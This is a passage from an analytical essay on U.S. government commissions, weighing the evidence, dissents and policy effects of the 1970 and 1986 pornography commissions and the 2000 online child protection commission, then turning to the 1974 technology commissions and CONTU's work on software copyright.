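The commission's proposal to ban commercial sales to children is a good test of this account. Half of American boys had seen depictions of intercourse by age 15, usually through friends and rarely through shops, so the ban would not have prevented most of their exposure. The research on adults also gave no reason to expect harm to adolescents. The commission defended the restriction by citing the shortage of research on children and the public's opposition to letting them see such material. Weldon Johnson suspected that members also feared losing Congress's support for their other proposals, and that they felt there was "something just not quite right" about children looking at sexual pictures.

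Weldon Johnson was there and had little reason to invent a story that made his own commission look worse, though he may have been disappointed that commissioners ignored work he had helped produce. His account makes it doubtful that the research converted many members. The research may still have influenced the report by giving members who already leaned towards repeal the confidence to recommend it, and by leaving opponents with little evidence linking pornography to crime.

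### How the 1986 commission worked

Hudson's commission relied heavily on hearings. After an opening session in Washington, it held hearings in Chicago on law enforcement, in Houston on behavioural science, in Los Angeles on the industry, in Miami on child pornography and in New York on organised crime. In Houston the commissioners also visited three adult bookshops, where, according to Time, they watched a vice squad at work.

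Hearings can reveal abuses that a survey would miss, and some women described severe abuse by men who used pornography. But hearings are a poor way to find out how common something is. People harmed by pornography may testify despite the distress, while satisfied customers have little reason to discuss their habits in front of reporters. The commissioners acknowledged this bias and said they would not draw percentages from the testimony. Becker and Ellen Levine, the editor of *Woman's Day*, thought the bias had affected the commission's judgement anyway. They wrote that the films and magazines shown at the hearings had been skewed towards very violent and degrading material, and that nobody had measured its share of the market.

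Staff members wrote an early draft under the executive director, Alan Sears, a former federal prosecutor. Time's *Sex Busters* calls him an ardent campaigner against pornography. Schauer thought the draft oversimplified the issue and relied on bizarre cases. He wrote his own 200-page draft, which gave more weight to free speech and became the basis of the main part of the final report. This is some evidence that the members did not simply sign what the staff gave them, though it also means that the most careful part of the report owed much to one law professor.

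The end of the process was rushed. Commissioner Deanne Tilton-Durfee, who led a network of child abuse councils, complained that members had three days to review more than two thousand pages. Becker told reporters that members had not seen the final galleys, according to the Los Angeles Times' *More Vigorous Smut Prosecution Urged*.

### From the laboratory to sexual violence

The 1986 commissioners separately judged sexually violent material, degrading but nonviolent material, and material that was neither violent nor degrading, and added a short discussion of nudity. They were most confident about violent material. They thought degrading material had similar effects on attitudes but called the evidence more tentative. They could not agree about material that was neither. Some thought it harmful on the whole, mainly because it showed sex without love or commitment, while others thought much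 of it was harmless or even useful.

Dividing pornography into classes improved on the 1970 commission's approach, because a film of a willing couple and a film of a rape could plausibly affect viewers differently. But the boundaries between classes were unclear. The later report said that most of the material on sale was degrading, yet, as EBSCO notes, it never gave a percentage for each class. Becker and Levine called such estimates "guesstimates". They also pointed out that men and women often disagree about what is degrading to women.

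The central finding, about violent material, rested mainly on experiments. To measure the effect on crime directly, a researcher would have to show violent pornography to a randomly chosen half of a large group of men and count the rapes each half later committed. No one could ethically do this, so researchers measured substitutes. They recorded aggression in a laboratory, asked men how likely they would be to force a woman into sex, or had them judge a rapist in a simulated trial. Random assignment is good evidence that the films caused any difference between the groups on these measures. But the experiments did not measure rape itself, and the subjects were mostly male students taking psychology courses.

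The commissioners reasoned that exposure to sexually violent material made men behave more aggressively towards women in these experiments, and that more such aggression across a large population would produce more sexual violence. They concluded that heavy exposure to such material is one cause of "antisocial acts of sexual violence" and, among some groups of people, perhaps of acts that break the law. They admitted that the link between aggression and sexual violence was an assumption that the experiments alone did not establish, but defended it with clinical evidence and what they called their own common sense.

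The conclusion depends on the middle step, which may be true but hides several uncertainties. A student in an experiment knows that a researcher has approved the situation and that he will not go to prison. The effect may also fade before he meets anyone he could hurt. The commission also reported that violent material made viewers more likely to believe that women enjoy force and less likely to blame a rapist. These attitudes are ugly and could well contribute to crime, but we cannot tell from changes in questionnaire scores how many men, if any, will act differently.

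A further problem came from an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Linz, in which nonviolent pornography did not change how subjects judged a rapist and his victim in a simulated trial two days later. Four extremely violent R-rated films, with much less sexual content, changed their judgements dramatically. In a statement printed with the report, a commissioner warned that the subjects might have been unused to such films and reacted out of shock, and that Linz had not tested films that were both violent and highly explicit. The commissioner also noted that the effects seemed to reverse completely over six months after Linz discussed the films with his subjects in later sessions.

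If violence causes most of the harm, obscenity law is a poor remedy, because it applies to explicit sex and not to most violent films. The commissioners partly recognised this, writing that once a film had clearly linked sex and violence, the effects did not seem to grow with sexual explicitness. They cited "slasher" films as an example. But the attorney general had asked them about pornography, and they mostly recommended tougher enforcement of obscenity laws. Linz, Edward Donnerstein and Steven Penrod, who studied the effects of such films, later criticised both the findings and the recommendations. Other psychologists objected that the commission had generalised too far from laboratory work to justify such broad legal remedies.

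### The dissent of Becker and Levine

The report described the finding on violent material as unanimous. But Becker said before publication that social scientists had not shown that even violent pornography causes crime, and the Los Angeles Times reported that Levine and Tilton-Durfee joined in her objections. When the report came out, The MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour named Becker and Levine as the two dissenters. Anyone who read only the main text would have thought the panel agreed more than it did.

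Becker and Levine supported vigorous prosecution of child pornography and thought sexually violent material also justified stronger enforcement. They accepted that such material seemed to change attitudes for a time, but they did not know how long the change lasted or whether it led anyone to act. They concluded that nonviolent, nondegrading material had shown no negative effect on adults. They also opposed mandatory prison sentences and several other proposals because the panel had heard too little evidence about them.

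The dissenters also objected to the commission's design. They thought that eleven people working in their spare time could not complete a comprehensive study in a year, and that mental health researchers should have taken up much of the subject. The panel had never agreed on a definition of antisocial behaviour. The dissent carries extra weight because Becker knew both the research and the offenders through her profession. She did not claim that violent pornography is harmless, and her argument does not prove that it is.

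The Surgeon General, the head of the U.S. Public Health Service, had agreed to give the commission a summary of the evidence. He convened twenty specialists in medicine, mental health, communications and social science for a two-day workshop. They discussed research papers and tried to agree on what was known, what was plausible but unproven, and what to study next. The Surgeon General's report (1986) includes papers by Donnerstein and by Neil Malamuth, who considered whether sexually violent media indirectly contributed to antisocial behaviour. The report's covering letter to Meese is dated August 1, 1986, after the commission had published its own report.

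The workshop had a narrower aim than the commission. Its participants wanted only to describe the evidence and thought judges and legislators should decide policy. Separating the two tasks lets scientists agree with a finding without also having to endorse a policy such as a prison sentence.

The Surgeon General also summarised two foreign inquiries. A British committee that reported in 1979 reached conclusions similar to those of the 1970 American commission, although a critic accused it of leaving out relevant studies. A Canadian committee reported in 1985 that some studies had found effects, but that the research as a whole was contradictory and too inconclusive to guide policy. The Canadian report is more informative because it came only a year before Hudson's, so new research probably explains little of the difference between them. The two bodies seem to have disagreed mainly about how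 much proof a government needs.

### Schauer's defence of the causal claim

Schauer answered the critics by explaining what he thought a causal claim meant. *Thinking about Causation, with Special Reference to Pornography* (Schauer, 1987) compares such a claim to saying that smoking causes cancer or that drinking causes car accidents. Most smokers never get lung cancer, and many people who have never smoked do, but we still say that smoking causes cancer because it raises the probability.

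As an invented example, suppose that 100 men in a million would commit a sexual assault in a given year without seeing violent pornography, and 105 would do so after seeing it. The material would cause five assaults a year in Schauer's sense, although 999,895 of the men who saw it committed none. Nobody could tell which five of the 105 men would not have committed an assault without it. Each of the five assaults might also have had other causes, such as drink or a violent childhood.

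The commission's finding can be true even though millions of men look at pornography without attacking anyone and rape existed before magazines. The commission did not say that pornography "in and of itself" causes sexual crime, a claim Becker and Levine called simplistic, and it had a whole section on multiple causes. Schauer also did not invent this notion of cause to rescue the report. Schauer and Spellman (2020) argue in *Probabilistic Causation in the Law* that the law often reasons about probabilities, especially when it makes general rules rather than assigning blame for a particular act.

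But Schauer's account only clarifies what the commission needed to show, without supplying the evidence. Researchers established the danger of smoking by following smokers and non-smokers and counting the cancers. The commission had no comparable count of assaults and had to infer an increase in assaults from aggression in the laboratory. A probabilistic claim also leaves open the size of the effect. The claim would be true whether assaults rose from 100 to 105 or from 100 to 200, yet a legislature might reasonably respond very differently to those two increases.

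The two commissions' findings on crime could both be true. The 1970 commission denied that explicit material in general was a significant cause of crime, while the 1986 commission asserted that one violent kind was a cause, without saying how large. The 1970 commission never claimed that erotica had no effect on anyone. It wrote that no study could prove that erotic material had never contributed to a sex crime, and Weldon Johnson thought the research implied a small but real probability of harm. He noticed that a scientist who hears "a small probability" tries to measure it, while others hear "some people might" and begin to speculate.

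The commissions also disagreed about the burden of proof. The 1970 majority would restrict adults only if there was a clear threat of harm, so weak evidence of harm counted in favour of repeal. Cline thought the burden should fall on people who wanted to change the law. Two psychiatrists on the commission, Morris Lipton and Edward Greenwood, replied that erotica would so far have met even the standards for new drugs, which must pass tests before sale. The 1986 commissioners rejected any demand for conclusive proof. They said they needed less evidence to call something harmful than to recommend punishing people for it. Since the Supreme Court already allowed governments to ban obscenity, they also did not think they had to meet the highest constitutional standard.

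### How independent were they?

Barry Lynn of the ACLU told The MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour that the 1986 report showed only what "a biased, pro-censorship commission" would write if given money and a year. The New Republic's *Big Boobs* said the report was designed to be the opposite of its predecessor. Good circumstantial evidence supports this view. The attorney general, whose department prosecutes obscenity, chose the members and worded the mandate. A prosecutor chaired the panel, and an opponent of pornography directed the staff. The main findings were also presumably what the administration wanted.

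Even so, the commission exercised independent judgment. Its members replaced much of the staff's draft, recorded their disagreement about nonviolent material, and advised prosecutors not to spend resources on books without pictures unless children were involved. They also described the weaknesses of their evidence more frankly than many critics admitted, but often reached confident conclusions despite those weaknesses.

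The 1970 commission has the better claim to independence. Congress created it, one president chose almost all its members, and it reported under another, so no single official controlled it. It paid for new studies without knowing how they would turn out, and it recommended something that few elected politicians wanted. But its members still had their own opinions, and Weldon Johnson's account suggests that many of them used the research to support those opinions. Eighteen other people could have read the same volumes, agreed that nobody had shown a link with crime, and still recommended keeping the laws.

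### What crime rates can add

Crime statistics avoid the main weakness of the experiments because they count actual offences. The best-known case is Denmark, which lifted its restrictions on pornography for adults in the late 1960s. In 1970, the Danish criminologist Berl Kutchinsky began publishing on what happened to sex crimes afterwards. A summary on the culture website Jahsonic credits him with finding that sex crimes against children fell from 30 per 100,000 people in 1965 to about 5 per 100,000 in 1982. These figures are second-hand and should be treated as approximate, and most of the period they cover came after the American commission reported.

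A fall of that size is hard to reconcile with pornography being a major cause of such crimes. It is much weaker evidence for Kutchinsky's conclusion that pornography prevents them by giving potential offenders another outlet, because policing, attitudes to sex and people's willingness to report offences could all have changed over seventeen years.

The 1986 report drew on American research that found higher rates of sex crimes where sex magazines had higher circulation. Murray Straus, one of the researchers, wrote to the commission that his work did not demonstrate that pornography causes rape, and that the problem was violence in the media, not sex. Places with high circulation may differ in other ways that affect crime, such as the number of young single men who live there.

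Some later writers concluded that studies of crime rates were inconclusive, and gave more weight to laboratory research on violent films. Kutchinsky objected in *The Politics of Pornography Research* that they had misunderstood his work and that the studies were not inconclusive. He had a point about the large effects that many people feared in the 1960s, since a great increase in rape or child abuse after legalisation should have shown up in the figures. On that question the Danish evidence favours the 1970 report. But national totals could easily hide a small increase in such crimes among a few men who watch a great deal of violent material, and the 1986 commission claimed an effect close to this.

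## What became of the two pornography reports

Politicians judged both reports without waiting for better evidence about crime. The Senate condemned the 1970 report within two weeks of publication, and Attorney General Meese announced a programme based on the 1986 report within four months. Half a century after the first report, American adults can watch almost any pornography they like, much as the 1970 commission wanted, and federal prosecutors have largely stopped doing what the 1986 commission asked of them. This does not show that the 1970 report changed policy, because a government can adopt a commission's position for reasons unrelated to its report.

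### Nixon and the Senate reject the 1970 report

The White House began to distance itself from the commission in August 1970, after newspapers described a draft of the report. Attorney General John Mitchell wanted to ban pornography even if it did no harm. According to Gould, the White House also assigned a speechwriter, Patrick Buchanan, to help Charles Keating with his dissent. The dissent was part of the commission's report, and the president was preparing to reject the rest.

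On October 13 the Senate voted 60 to 5 to reject the report. John McClellan, the Arkansas Democrat who sponsored the resolution, said that Congress might as well have asked pornographers to write the report. Clifford Case, Jacob Javits, George McGovern, Walter Mondale and Stephen Young voted no. The vote had no legal effect, and about a third of the Senate did not take part. Because it came three weeks before the midterm elections, it is much better evidence of what senators thought their voters wanted than of whether they had weighed the research. Five months later Senator Allen Ellender told the American Library Association that he had not had time to read the full report.

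On October 24, President Nixon rejected the commission's "morally bankrupt conclusions" in his *Statement About the Report of the Commission on Obscenity and Pornography* (Nixon, 1970), which his staff handed out at a union hall in Baltimore while he campaigned for Republican candidates. He called on every state to outlaw smut. He argued that if filthy books did no lasting harm to a man's character, then great books could do it no good, and that "centuries of civilization and 10 minutes of common sense" showed otherwise.

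With that argument, Nixon disputed a broader claim than the commission had made, since its researchers had not measured anyone's character. His point about children was stronger. He thought it unworkable to let adults buy pornography freely while keeping it from children, and the commission's figures partly supported him, since boys mostly got explicit pictures from friends.

The commission's recommendations were rejected 24 days after it reported. Its former executive director, W. Cody Wilson, protested that they largely overlapped with proposals Nixon had sent to Congress in 1969. Congress was already acting on one shared concern, unwanted sexual mail. In August the House had voted 322 to 5 to prohibit sending salacious advertising across state lines, according to Voteview's *91st Congress > House > Vote 317*. A week before the report came out, the Senate had voted 79 to 0 for a bill to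 protect people from offensive mail, according to Voteview's *91st Congress > Senate > Vote 544*. Both votes agreed with the commission's advice about unsolicited advertisements, but they can't be credited to the commission because they came before its report.

Nobody with much power took up the rest. The American Library Association and two dozen other organisations called for a full public debate, and the association sent their statement to members of Congress. When Senator McClellan demanded to know how many of the association's members had approved the statement, the head of its Washington office advised colleagues to say as little as possible. The commission had closed and left no successor to argue for its findings.

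### The Supreme Court uses the dissent

Since 1957 the Supreme Court had held that the First Amendment does not protect obscenity, a legal category narrower than pornography. In 1969 it ruled that a state could not punish someone for keeping obscene material at home. The 1970 commission's lawyers took the 1969 ruling as a sign that general bans on obscenity were constitutionally doubtful. In their dissent, Hill and Link replied that the 1957 ruling was still the law. They also denied that prosecutors had to prove a work was "utterly without redeeming social value", because only three justices had ever endorsed that requirement.

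The Court agreed with Hill and Link on both points in June 1973. *Miller v. California* concerned a man who had mailed sexually explicit advertisements to people who had not asked for them. Chief Justice Warren Burger used the case to write a new test. A work is obscene if it meets three conditions:

- the average person, applying the standards of the local community, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a "prurient" (roughly, unhealthy or shameful) interest in sex;
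- it shows sexual conduct, which state law must specifically define, in a patently offensive way;
- as a whole, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

The third condition made prosecution easier. Publishers could previously hope to escape conviction by adding a little social commentary to give a work some value, but now that value had to be serious. Juries could also apply their own community's standards rather than national ones.

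*Paris Adult Theatre v. Slaton*, decided the same day, dealt more directly with the commission's main recommendation. A cinema in Georgia had shown two explicit films to adults who had chosen to see them. The commission would have left the cinema alone, but the Court held that states could ban such films. In a passage that *The Myth Revisited* (Kinsley, 2026) quotes at length, Burger wrote that the Hill-Link minority report indicated "at least an arguable correlation between obscene material and crime". He conceded that nobody had conclusively proved a connection, but thought a legislature could reasonably assume one. He also gave weight to the quality of life and the tone of commerce in cities, reasons that did not depend on a link to crime. Justice William O. Douglas, dissenting in *Miller*, cited the commission's report instead.

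A dissent can outlive a majority report because dissenters and the majority have different things to prove. The 1970 majority wanted to change the law, so it had to persuade politicians that the existing law was unnecessary. Hill and Link wanted to keep the law, and once the Supreme Court had decided that a legislature needed only a reasonable belief in harm, they just had to show that informed people still disagreed. A dissent at the back of the same government volume was enough to do that. Keating wrote a separate opinion because he feared that the report would sway the courts and wanted judges to have his full dissent at hand. Later judges treat a Supreme Court opinion as precedent whether or not they read the research behind it.

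Burger would probably have reached the same decision without Hill and Link, though, because he had other grounds for it. Sunderland (1974), in *Obscenity*, blamed the conflict between the Court and the commission on weaknesses in the commission's research and recommendations. The Court's membership is a simpler explanation. The Court decided both cases by five votes to four, and Nixon had appointed four of the five justices in the majority. Those appointments did far more damage to the 1970 report than his statement did. Three of the dissenters, led by William Brennan, would have stopped governments from suppressing sexual material altogether unless it reached children or was forced on unwilling adults. That was very nearly the commission's position, and with Douglas it had four votes.

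The 1970 report may still have had some influence at trial. In Reason's *Untruth and Consequences*, Philip Nobile says that defence lawyers cited the commission's findings against federal prosecutors, who found convictions hard to get and lost interest in pornographic films. By his count, prosecutors obtained no indictments of producers of adult pornography in 1983. Nobile co-wrote a book attacking the 1986 commission and gives no figures for how often lawyers used the 1970 report, but his account is plausible and is the best evidence that the 1970 findings had any practical effect.

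### From the 1986 report to federal policy

The 1986 commission affected what Americans could buy before it published its report. In February 1986 its executive director, Alan Sears, told about two dozen companies by letter that a witness had accused them of selling pornography. He invited them to respond before the commission decided how to identify distributors in its report, and said it would take silence to mean they had no objection. Southland, the owner of 7-Eleven, soon stopped selling *Playboy* and *Penthouse* in the thousands of shops it ran itself. Playboy sued, and in July a federal judge ordered the commission to withdraw the letter and not to publish a list of the companies. Religious groups had been picketing 7-Eleven for some time, so the letter may only have tipped the decision. Still, a commission with only advisory powers had helped to remove lawful magazines from shops,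 and the court order did not bring them back.

The report came out in July 1986. In October Meese announced a seven-point programme that followed it closely, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meese Targets Child Porn, Cable Shows*. Barry Lynn of the ACLU said Meese was under intense pressure from anti-pornography groups, several of which were planning demonstrations in Washington. Unlike the 1970 majority, the commissioners had allies who would keep pressing the government. About four years later, a vice president of Focus on the Family, James Dobson's organisation, was still calling for more prosecutions.

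In February 1987, seven months after receiving the report, Meese (1987) described his progress to officials in Los Angeles. He had created a centre to collect model indictments and legal briefs, and was forming a task force with six lawyers in Washington. Each of the 93 U.S. attorneys, the chief federal prosecutors in their districts, would name a specialist in obscenity and child pornography. But his summary of the findings went further than the report. He said that almost all pornography involved violence, and that there were "empirically verifiable connections" between pornography and violent sex crimes. The commissioners had put violent material in a separate category, and had admitted that the link they drew to crime rested partly on an assumption.

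Accounts differ on how many recommendations the report made. Gould and the Los Angeles Times' *Meese Panel Asks Porn Crackdown* give 92, Reason gives 87, and Schultz, who says that many were never acted on, gives 36. Nobody appears to have published a full tally of which ones the government adopted, but the fate of several important proposals is clear.

| Proposal | Result |
|---|---|
| A special federal team to prosecute obscenity | Created in 1987, and later turned mainly to crimes against children |
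| Obscenity investigations by every U.S. attorney | Ordered by Meese, but by about 1990 fewer than half had active cases, according to Lynn |
| Simpler proof that material crossed state lines | Enacted in 1988 |
| Seizure of offenders' profits and property | Enacted in 1988, though a court struck down seizure before trial |
| Records proving performers' ages | Enacted in 1988, struck down in 1989, rewritten in 1990 and still law |
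| A felony of possessing child pornography | Enacted in federal law in 1990 |
| A minimum age of 21 for performers | Proposed by Meese, but Congress kept the limit at 18 |

Six of the seven proposals were adopted at least in part, which is about 7 percent of the commission's 92 recommendations. This figure is a minimum, because many of the recommendations were addressed to states, police forces, prisons, social services and private citizens, whose responses are much harder to trace. The commission probably succeeded by Tama's two-year measure, because Meese set up the prosecution team in time, although Congress passed its law a few months after the two years ended.

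That law, the Child Protection and Obscenity Enforcement Act of 1988, required anyone who produced or distributed certain sexual images to keep proof of the performers' ages, going back to 1978. A film studio can ask an actor for a birth certificate, but a bookseller has no way to know when every model in an art book was born. The American Library Association and others sued, and in May 1989 a federal court threw out the record-keeping rules as an impossible burden.

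In 2006 federal prosecutors used the rewritten rules against the company behind the *Girls Gone Wild* videos and obtained three guilty pleas and $2.1 million in fines. The official in charge believed the case had changed the industry more than any earlier obscenity prosecution, according to *Is General Obscenity Still Illegal?* (Yenor and Pirc 2026), a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation. Within months, commercial producers had hired lawyers and compliance officers. The rules lasted partly because they protect children without restricting what adults may watch.

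### How prosecutions rose and fell

Trueman (2005), a former head of the federal obscenity unit, told a Senate committee that the 1986 commission had prompted a surge in prosecutions from 1987. He had an obvious interest in the unit's reputation, but the timing supports his claim. According to Reason, obscenity indictments rose from none in 1983 to 66 in 1987, then fell to 37 in 1988. By about 1990 the unit had 11 lawyers and a budget of $1,376,000 to cover an industry that took in an estimated $8 billion a year.

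The unit used the *Miller* test's reliance on community standards to bring cases where prosecutors expected jurors to be strict. A postal inspector would order the most extreme videotapes in a mail-order catalogue and have them sent to an address in a place such as Utah or Alabama, and the seller would then face trial there. The Court's 1973 decisions had provided the legal means for these prosecutions, and the commission's 1986 report gave officials a reason to bring them.

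Federal enforcement of obscenity law declined in the 1990s. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Child Pornography and Obscenity Crimes* (2001) counted 44 federal obscenity cases prosecuted in 1992, 11 in 1999 and 20 in 2000. Prosecutions for child pornography rose from 104 to 563 between 1992 and 2000. These figures are not directly comparable with the 1980s indictments because U.S. attorneys recorded only the most serious charge in each case before 1992. Yenor and Pirc write that the government prosecuted fewer than 20 people for obscenity between 1994 and 2002, which is hard to reconcile with the inspector general's 136 cases from 1994 to 2000 unless they counted much more narrowly.

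Policy explains part of the change. *Prosecutions Under Federal Obscenity Statutes*, a Justice Department memo from the Clinton years, gave priority to cases involving children. Prosecutors also had good reason to prefer these cases, because 89 percent of child pornography defendants were convicted, compared with 63 percent of obscenity defendants, and courts dismissed about 30 percent of obscenity cases. In addition, the internet made it unclear which community's standards applied to a website that people could open anywhere.

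Congress continued to voice support for enforcement. In November 2003 it passed a resolution, by unanimous consent in the Senate, urging vigorous use of the obscenity laws, according to Morality in Media's *Passage of Senate Concurrent Resolution 77 will help dispel false notions* (2003). Like the 1970 vote, the resolution did not require anyone to act. It cited the 1986 report, according to the Women's Congressional Policy Institute's *Committee Approves Resolution Calling for Enforcement of Obscenity Laws*.

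A more serious attempt began in 2005, when the Bush administration set up an Obscenity Prosecution Task Force. It had at most four lawyers and five investigators. It won convictions, mostly of people who sold violent or otherwise extreme films, but Yenor and Pirc concede that it never really affected free internet pornography. FBI guidelines limited it to the most extreme material, and it depended on U.S. attorneys, many of whom declined its cases or moved slowly. The Obama administration closed it in 2011. Donald Trump signed a pledge during the 2016 campaign to enforce the obscenity laws, but as The Washington Times (2019) reported, the prosecutions did not follow.

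Kinsley, an Ohio appeals judge and law professor, examined cases from 2015 to 2025 and found that federal obscenity prosecutions of online adult pornography had vanished. The few remaining federal obscenity cases all involved children. States had mostly shifted from prosecuting commercial sellers to prosecuting people who made or shared sexual images without a participant's consent. Prosecutors were now using obscenity law mainly to protect particular victims rather than public morals.

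### The online child protection commission of 2000

While federal prosecutors were losing interest in adult pornography, Congress was trying to keep children from seeing it online. The Communications Decency Act of 1996 made it a crime to send "indecent" material to minors over the internet. The Supreme Court struck down those provisions in 1997 because they were vague and restricted too much speech between adults. Congress tried again in 1998 with the Child Online Protection Act, which required commercial websites to check visitors' ages, for example by asking for a credit card, before showing them material harmful to minors.

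The same act created a commission, drawn mostly from internet businesses, to find ways of reducing children's access to such material. In its October 2000 report, the commission compared filters, age checks and other methods for their effectiveness, cost, and effects on privacy and free speech. On a ten-point scale for effectiveness, it gave filters run by an internet provider 7.4, filters on a family's own computer 6.5, independent adult identification schemes 5.9 and credit card checks 5.5. These scores were the commissioners' judgements, not measurements of how many children each method stopped. The commission thought no single technology would be enough, and it mainly recommended public education, voluntary use of the tools and better enforcement of existing law.

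Justice Anthony Kennedy cited the scores against the 1998 act in the Supreme Court's majority opinion in *Ashcroft v. ACLU* in 2004. A law that restricts speech because of its content normally has to use the least restrictive effective means, and a commission that Congress itself had created had rated filters above age checks. The Court left in place an order blocking the law, which never took effect. Justice Stephen Breyer objected in dissent that filters were already on sale in 1998, so calling them an alternative amounted to telling Congress to do nothing.

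This commission had almost no visible effect on Congress. Two months after it reported, Congress went beyond the voluntary measures the commission preferred and required schools and libraries that took certain federal subsidies to install filters. But of the three commissions on sexual material, it has the clearest claim to have influenced a court. The Court had to decide whether something less restrictive would work at least as well, and the majority used the commission's findings as evidence. The 1970 commission's evidence about crime was of little use in *Paris* because the Court had decided that Georgia did not need proof.

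The influence lasted about twenty years. Texas passed a law requiring age checks on commercial websites where more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld it by six votes to three in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. The majority applied a more lenient standard that does not require a state to choose the least restrictive method, so the law could stand even if filters scored better. The justices also stressed how much had changed since the earlier case, when many homes had no internet connection and children did not carry smartphones. By the time of the ruling, more than twenty other states had similar laws.

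### Which report does today's law resemble?

The Congressional Research Service's *Obscenity and Indecency* explains that the Constitution generally protects pornography, but not obscenity or child pornography. Federal law still makes it a felony to mail, import or sell obscene material, even to adults who want it. The 1970 commission asked for the repeal of these laws, so on paper it failed. In practice, adults have something close to the freedom it recommended, while states restrict minors' access. The massive programme of sex education it also wanted never happened.

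By contrast, Congress wrote several of the 1986 commission's proposals into law, and some are still in force, but the government has given up the campaign against adult obscenity that they were meant to support. The measures concerning children have lasted best, including the record-keeping rules and the crime of possessing child pornography. Both commissions wanted to restrict children's access to pornography, as today's age checks do. Most politicians have wanted the same since before 1970, so the checks may not be due to either report.

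To show that the 1970 report influenced today's position, we would need to find officials who acted differently because of it. Defence lawyers' use of the report in the 1970s may be an example, but the evidence goes no further. A president, the Senate and the Supreme Court had rejected its main recommendation by 1973. The lasting fall in prosecutions came about twenty years later, after a second commission had contradicted the first and a new federal unit had spent several years bringing cases. The officials who let enforcement lapse cited child protection, scarce resources and the difficulty of applying local standards to the internet, not the 1970 research.

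Technology and markets explain the change better, and it could have happened without the 1970 commission. The *Miller* test suited a trade in which a seller mailed a tape and a jury in the buyer's town could judge it. Online, the supply was enormous and often free, much of it came from abroad, and new sites quickly replaced any that closed. By 2006 Americans were spending $2.84 billion a year on internet pornography, according to a rough estimate in the ABA Journal's *The End of the Net Porn Wars*. Federal courts also read a 1996 law as shielding platforms from liability for what their users post. As prosecutors did less, people grew more used to explicit material, which made it harder to persuade juries that it offended the community.

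The 1986 report has a better claim to influence, at least for a few years. The unit, the training and the draft laws came after the report, and Meese said he was carrying out its recommendations. But the administration had asked for ways to contain pornography and presumably wanted to prosecute more of it anyway, so the commission may mostly have affected the campaign's timing and details and given it some authority. Once later administrations had other priorities, the report was not enough to keep the campaign going.

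Because Congress never repealed the obscenity laws, the present freedom depends on prosecutors' choices, and an attorney general could end it without Congress. Project 2025, a set of policy proposals that the Heritage Foundation published in 2023, called for outlawing pornography and imprisoning its producers. In June 2026 Yenor and Pirc argued for a new federal task force, taking *Paxton* as a sign that the courts had become more receptive. Federal records show no revival in prosecutions so far. TRAC, a research centre that compiles federal enforcement records, lists two prosecutions in fiscal year 2026 under the law against mailing obscene matter.

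## Four technology commissions Congress created in 1974

Between July 12 and December 31, 1974, Congress created four commissions on mostly technical subjects: research on human subjects, electronic payments, the copyright of computer programs, and the privacy of personal records. Few Americans at the time had an opinion about whether loading a program into a computer infringed its author's copyright. All four commissions delivered their main reports in 1977 or 1978, so they were advising much the same politicians.

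The four commissions' results differed widely. Congress enacted the software proposals almost word for word, and a government department turned the advice on human research into rules that still apply in revised form. Congress also passed a consumer law on electronic payments, though the commission on that subject may have had little influence on it. Most of the privacy proposals were never adopted.

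### Software copyright

When computers arrived, American copyright law dated from 1909. In 1908, the Supreme Court had ruled that a piano roll, the perforated paper that drives a player piano, was part of a machine and not a copy of the music. A program on magnetic tape resembled a piano roll. According to the National Academies, the Copyright Office began registering programs in 1964, but only under its "rule of doubt" and only if the owner deposited the full text.

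By 1967 Congress was trying to replace the 1909 copyright law, but a dispute over computers threatened to delay the bill. According to CONTU's *Final Report* (1978), organisations that used copyrighted works in computer systems wanted a three-year moratorium on lawsuits over that use, and authors and publishers threatened to fight the whole bill if it included one. Senator John McClellan found a compromise in which Section 117 of the bill would leave the law on computer uses unchanged while a commission worked out what should replace it.

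Congress created the National Commission on New Technological Uses of Copyrighted Works, known as CONTU, on December 31, 1974, and passed the new copyright law in 1976 with section 117 as a placeholder. CONTU had not recommended anything by then, but the commissioners thought their appointment might have helped make agreement on the law possible.

President Gerald Ford took seven months to name the members, and Congress later gave the commission seven extra months. Four members came from copyright owners, four from users and four from the general public, and the Librarian of Congress also had a vote. Stern (1985) points out in *Section 117 of the Copyright Act* that none of the commissioners was a computer scientist, an electrical engineer or an official of a computer manufacturer. They relied on witnesses for technical knowledge.

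The majority wanted Congress to state clearly that copyright covers computer programs. They reasoned that placing a work in a computer makes a copy of it, so a customer who ran a program might be infringing. CONTU therefore drafted a new section 117 that would let the "rightful possessor" of a program keep a backup, and copy or adapt the program where this was an essential step in using it on a machine. A firm could, for example, add a feature or translate the program into another programming language, which CONTU compared to writing notes in the margins of a book. The firm could not sell its adapted version without the copyright owner's permission.

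### Hersey's dissent

John Hersey, the novelist who wrote *Hiroshima*, sat on CONTU as president of the Authors League of America. In the *Dissent of Commissioner Hersey*, he accepted that copyright should protect what programmers write for other people to read, but argued that a finished program controls a machine and communicates with nobody. He compared it to a cam, a shaped piece of metal that can make a drill advance, pause, retract and stop at a set depth. An engineer may first write out those movements as instructions, but nobody would call the cam a literary work. Hersey wanted Congress to exclude programs from copyright once they were in a form that could control a computer.

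Hersey also doubted that the industry needed copyright. He wrote that CONTU had not heard in any of its hearings of a single software theft that other laws could not deal with. Programmers were producing roughly a million programs a year, yet the Copyright Office had registered only 1,205 between 1964 and the start of 1977, and 971 of those came from IBM and Burroughs. A study CONTU had paid for, mostly of smaller software producers, found that copyright was "of monumental insignificance to the industry". Hersey suspected that the big manufacturers wanted it as one more way to tie their software to their own machines.

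The figures are good evidence that most software companies were managing without copyright in 1978. They were a poor guide to the next decade, when millions of people bought personal computers and could copy a program onto a cheap disk in minutes. Hersey relied on trade secret and contract law, which is much less useful against a stranger who has signed nothing.

His warning about competition was more perceptive. Cohen (1995), in *Reverse Engineering and the Rise of Electronic Vigilantism*, describes how the console makers Sega and Nintendo used "lock-out" programs to reject games they had not authorised. Accolade, an independent game developer, translated the code in Sega's cartridges into readable form to learn how to make its own games work on Sega's console. Sega sued for copyright infringement. In 1992 a federal appeals court largely sided with Accolade, holding that copying for this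 purpose could be fair use. Manufacturers did try to use copyright as Hersey had feared, but judges limited how far they could go.

### Enactment and one changed word

Congress adopted CONTU's software proposals in December 1980 as part of *Public Law 96-517*, which was mainly about patents. Stern complains that Congress acted in haste and left no record of what it meant by the new section 117. Cohen writes that copyright protection for software came "by committee and consensus, almost as an afterthought".

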